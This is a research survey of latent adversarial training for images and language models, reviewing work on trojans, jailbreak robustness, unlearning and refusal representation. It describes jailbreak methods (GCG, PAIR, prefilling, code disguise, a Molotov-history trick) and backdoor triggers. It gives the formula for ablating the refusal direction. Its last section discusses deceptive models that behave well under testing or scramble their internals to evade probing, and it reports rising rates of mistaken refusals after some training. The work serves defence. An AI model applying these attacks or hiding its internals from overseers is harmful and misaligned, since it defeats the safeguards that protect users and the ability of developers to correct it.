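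Yu and colleagues measured how much the hidden features contributed to LAFEAT on a network with ordinary PGD training. Accuracy was 47.06% under PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without hidden features, and 41.05% under the full attack. Hidden features lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points, so a pixel attacker gained little from the fragility of this network's hidden layers. Hidden features seem to help more when a defence makes the gradients at the output misleading. Against several such defences, PGD aimed only at a hidden block produced images that also fooled the final output.

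### The training objective

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation to a hidden layer during training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the two objectives in nearly the same form. Input training minimises

average of [ the maximum of L(g(f(x + d)), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

and latent training minimises

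average of [ the maximum of L(g(f(x) + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

In the second line, d is a list of changes to activations instead of pixels. PGD solves the inner problem in both cases.

Casper and colleagues want a model to withstand inputs that its developers never thought to test, and are not worried about an attacker who can edit activations. Many hidden changes correspond to no real input, which is an advantage for their purpose because training on them may also cover inputs that the developers' own attacks would miss.

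The attacked layer must not be too close to the output. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022), an early proposal for using the method against deceptive models, gives the example of a language model trained never to output the word "kill". An attacker at the last layer can push the activations towards that word, which reveals nothing about what the model would do by itself. Jermyn would therefore exclude the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10 as they moved the attack deeper, until they reached the last few layers. Choosing one of four layers at random for each training step worked about as well as the best single layer. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026), which perturbs hidden layers to improve ordinary accuracy, also recommends a middle-to-late layer for residual networks.

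The norm is harder to choose for hidden layers than for images. Every colour value has the same range, but one hidden unit may vary a hundred times as much as another. Casper and colleagues tried scaling the limit to each unit's usual variation and found no clear difference. A limit on each activation can also be too strict. A reader of Jermyn's essay imagined a model in which one very large activation triggers bad behaviour. An attacker who may change each activation only slightly can't trigger it, but one with an L1 or L2 limit can concentrate the whole allowed change on that activation. Later work on language models has mostly used the L2 norm.

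A limit on changes to a hidden layer has no plain meaning, unlike a per-pixel limit of 8/255. A network could double all its activations at one layer and halve the weights applied to them without changing its answers, but a fixed ε would then be only half as strong. Kumari and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the limit during training. Casper and colleagues tried a range of limits and say they know of no principled way to choose one. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an L2 limit of 6.0 at four places in a language model, but it is hard to judge how large a change that allows without knowing the typical size of the activations.

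### Failures that developers did not foresee

Casper and colleagues hypothesize that failures are easier to trigger from hidden layers than from the input. The space of possible inputs is vast, while hidden layers represent the concepts a model uses more compactly. To test this, they planted trojans in several models. A trojan is a response that a model learns from tampered training data and gives only when a particular trigger appears. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data with input attacks, hidden-layer attacks or random changes to the hidden layers, without using the triggers.

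For images, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 containing eight trojans for one pass through ImageNet. They then tested it on the triggers and on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection that they had not used in training. They ran each method with several limits, plotted clean accuracy against robustness for many saved versions of the network, and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than input training did, both for the unseen attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature, it improved the area by 1.5% more. These percentages compare improvements in area and are not percentage points of accuracy.

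Input training left most of the saved networks less robust to the unseen attacks than before, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues had found that training under such norms usually helped. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because robustness also improved in some of their own runs. The short fine-tuning may explain part of the difference.

The image result only weakly supports the hypothesis, because the attack changed the output of the last residual block. Only averaging and one linear layer come after that block, so the attacker could do little more than shift the category scores. Training against this probably makes the earlier layers separate the categories more widely. That may well improve robustness, but it is very different from finding a hidden mechanism that causes a failure.

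On text, latent training had a smaller advantage. Casper and colleagues trained a 24-layer language model to detect descriptions of people being injured. They compared attacking its third layer during training with attacking its embeddings, the lists of numbers that replace the tokens before the first layer. Latent training improved the trade-off by 1.1% more on adversarial texts written by people and by 1.0% more on trojans.

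They also fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2-7B on two datasets to make it forget undesirable text and trojans. On one dataset, all the methods made the same trade-off between keeping desirable text and forgetting undesirable text, but latent training was better at removing trojans. On the other, BeaverTails, latent training was better at forgetting undesirable text, while embedding-level training was better at removing trojans. With some settings, every method, including random changes, made a trojan stronger.

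Latent training also had one more setting to tune, the choice of layer. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and looked for high clean and robust performance. If they measured robustness with the same held-out attacks, those attacks were not entirely unforeseen.

### Targeted attacks inside language models

Developers of language models have a practical reason to attack hidden layers. PGD can't take small steps between tokens, so an attack on the text has to search through replacement tokens. A common attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to pick candidate replacements for the tokens in a string added to the prompt, then tests them. Running GCG on every training example takes too much computation.

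In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared training on token, embedding and hidden-layer attacks, using Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The GCG attack succeeded on 97% of reviews without a defence, 58% after token-level training, 8% after embedding-level training and 2% after hidden-layer training. Each step of token-level training took about 22 times as much computation as a step of hidden-layer training, though more rounds of token-level training might have improved its result. Hidden-layer training had the lowest accuracy on unattacked reviews, 95%, compared with 98% for embedding-level training. On a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, random tokens succeeded on 3% of reviews after embedding-level training and 6% after hidden-layer training.

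He and colleagues also froze the model and trained a small correction to the activations at one layer. The correction worked much better in the early or middle layers than in a late one. They suggest that by the late layers the attack's effect has spread too far for a small correction to remove. This is similar to the early-layer argument for images.

These classifiers have a correct label for every text, but a chat model can give many good and bad answers to the same request. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore aimed the hidden-layer attack at a particular bad answer. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmless answer, y, and a harmful answer, ỹ. The attack looks for the hidden change that makes ỹ most likely:

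minimum of L(g(f(x) + d), ỹ) over all d with ‖d‖₂ ≤ ε

Training then makes the model more likely to give y while this change is in place. An untargeted attack would only make y less likely. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, training on untargeted attacks worked about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse) and much worse against others. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the same targeted training to personality statements, using attacks that push the model to agree with undesirable ones.

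Sheshadri and colleagues attacked the residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. They changed it at four layers spread through the model, each with its own L2 limit, and only at the tokens of the prompt. In the jailbreak experiments, they combined this with attacks on the embeddings. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on Llama-3-8B:

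| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of harmful answers, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

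The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test embedding attacks alone on this model, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from attacking the hidden layers. They did on Llama-2-7B, where adding the hidden-layer attacks gave the best average robustness. On all but one measure, the combination also matched or beat a method that trained on GCG attacks, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Simple jailbreaks still worked on the Llama-3 model, such as asking about the history of Molotov cocktails for school and then asking how to make one.

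The method also weakened backdoors, or trojans. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For the phrase "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the average score was −10.1 before training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 after preference training with hidden-layer attacks. Without the phrase, the model trained with those attacks scored 4.0, so the phrase still had some effect. The training used no triggers, but it did use examples of harmful text, which a developer could not choose without some idea of what the backdoor would make the model do.

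They also trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Adding hidden-layer attacks to this training made the forgetting slightly more durable. Retraining repeatedly on just two of the forgotten documents restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without the attacks, and 59.9% in models trained with them.

### How refusal is represented afterwards

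Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined what the training changes inside a model. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the space of activations. To find it, a researcher averages the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtracts. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, an attacker with the model's weights can remove it from every list of activations, a:

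new a = a − (r·a) × r

The model then tends to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one with embedding-level training and one with Casper and colleagues' untargeted latent training at the fourth layer. Latent training made refusal more concentrated, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. The two most important directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless requests after latent training, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding-level training.

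This made refusal easier to remove. After an attack using each model's own refusal direction, the latent-trained model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained one 38.1%. With 520 requests, the difference between the latent-trained and original models could be due to chance, but the embedding-trained model clearly resisted the attack better. The direction taken from the latent-trained model was the most effective at removing refusal in all three models.

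The attack requires access to the activations, so it threatens models with public weights much more than those available only through a company's servers. It also tests a different kind of robustness than a jailbreak prompt does. The study covers only one model and an untargeted form of the training, but it shows that training against some changes to the activations may not protect against others.

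### Protection against other kinds of jailbreak

The most recent evidence suggests that targeted training also covers too few kinds of failure. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack aimed at one fixed harmful answer mostly trains a model against direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also use role play, other languages or computer code. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The attack scores measure how harmful and useful the answers were, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

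| Training | GCG | CodeChameleon (request disguised in code) | Few-shot | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 29.8 | 22.3 | 12.2 | 10.0% |
| Targeted latent training | 4.5 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 38.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 2.2 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 19.5% |

Targeted training nearly stopped GCG but hardly helped against requests disguised in code, and it almost quadrupled the number of mistaken refusals.

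Chen and colleagues' method learns a set of changes to an early layer without needing harmful answers as targets. It looks for changes whose average shifts in a later layer are large and point in different directions, by maximising the nuclear norm of the table of shifts. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but only about 1.41 if they are identical, so maximising the norm favours finding different failures over finding the same one twice. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these changes.

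Variety seems to matter more than the number of changes. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as training on all 512. On Llama-3, however, the method did slightly worse than targeted training against few-shot attacks, and it roughly doubled the original model's rate of mistaken refusals.

### Whether training could scramble a model's internals

Jermyn's proposal was aimed at deceptive models, a harder problem than jailbreaks. Such a model might behave well whenever it recognises a test, or turn harmful only after seeing the solution to a cryptographic problem that nobody can solve. No search over inputs would reveal the harmful behaviour. But if a switch inside the model controls that behaviour, an attacker with access to the model's internals, whom Jermyn calls the Surgeon, could flip it without solving the problem. The developer could then train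 the model to behave well even with the switch flipped.

A reader objected that this training could teach a model to scramble its internals instead. If the Surgeon could no longer find the switch, the training loss would fall but the harmful behaviour would remain. Another reader replied that a model could do this on purpose only if it knew its own activations and could control them, which would be difficult. Jermyn conceded that the training does push towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that the easiest way to do this would be for the model to become truly robust. The objector answered that the internals would only need to be too complicated for that particular Surgeon. A further reply was that developers can always make the Surgeon stronger, and that the hard part is keeping it weak enough for a good model to withstand.

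The objection applies even if a model doesn't scramble anything on purpose. Training can favour any weights that make the attack fail, and PGD training has already produced digit networks with thresholds that hid their weaknesses from gradient-based attacks. So far, the evidence from language models doesn't suggest widespread scrambling. Abbas and colleagues found that refusal became easier to locate after latent training, and Sheshadri and colleagues' models also resisted PAIR and prefilling, which don't use gradients. But none of these models was trying to hide anything from its developers. Jermyn thought the method could not repair a model that was already robustly deceptive, and that developers would therefore have to use it from the start of training.
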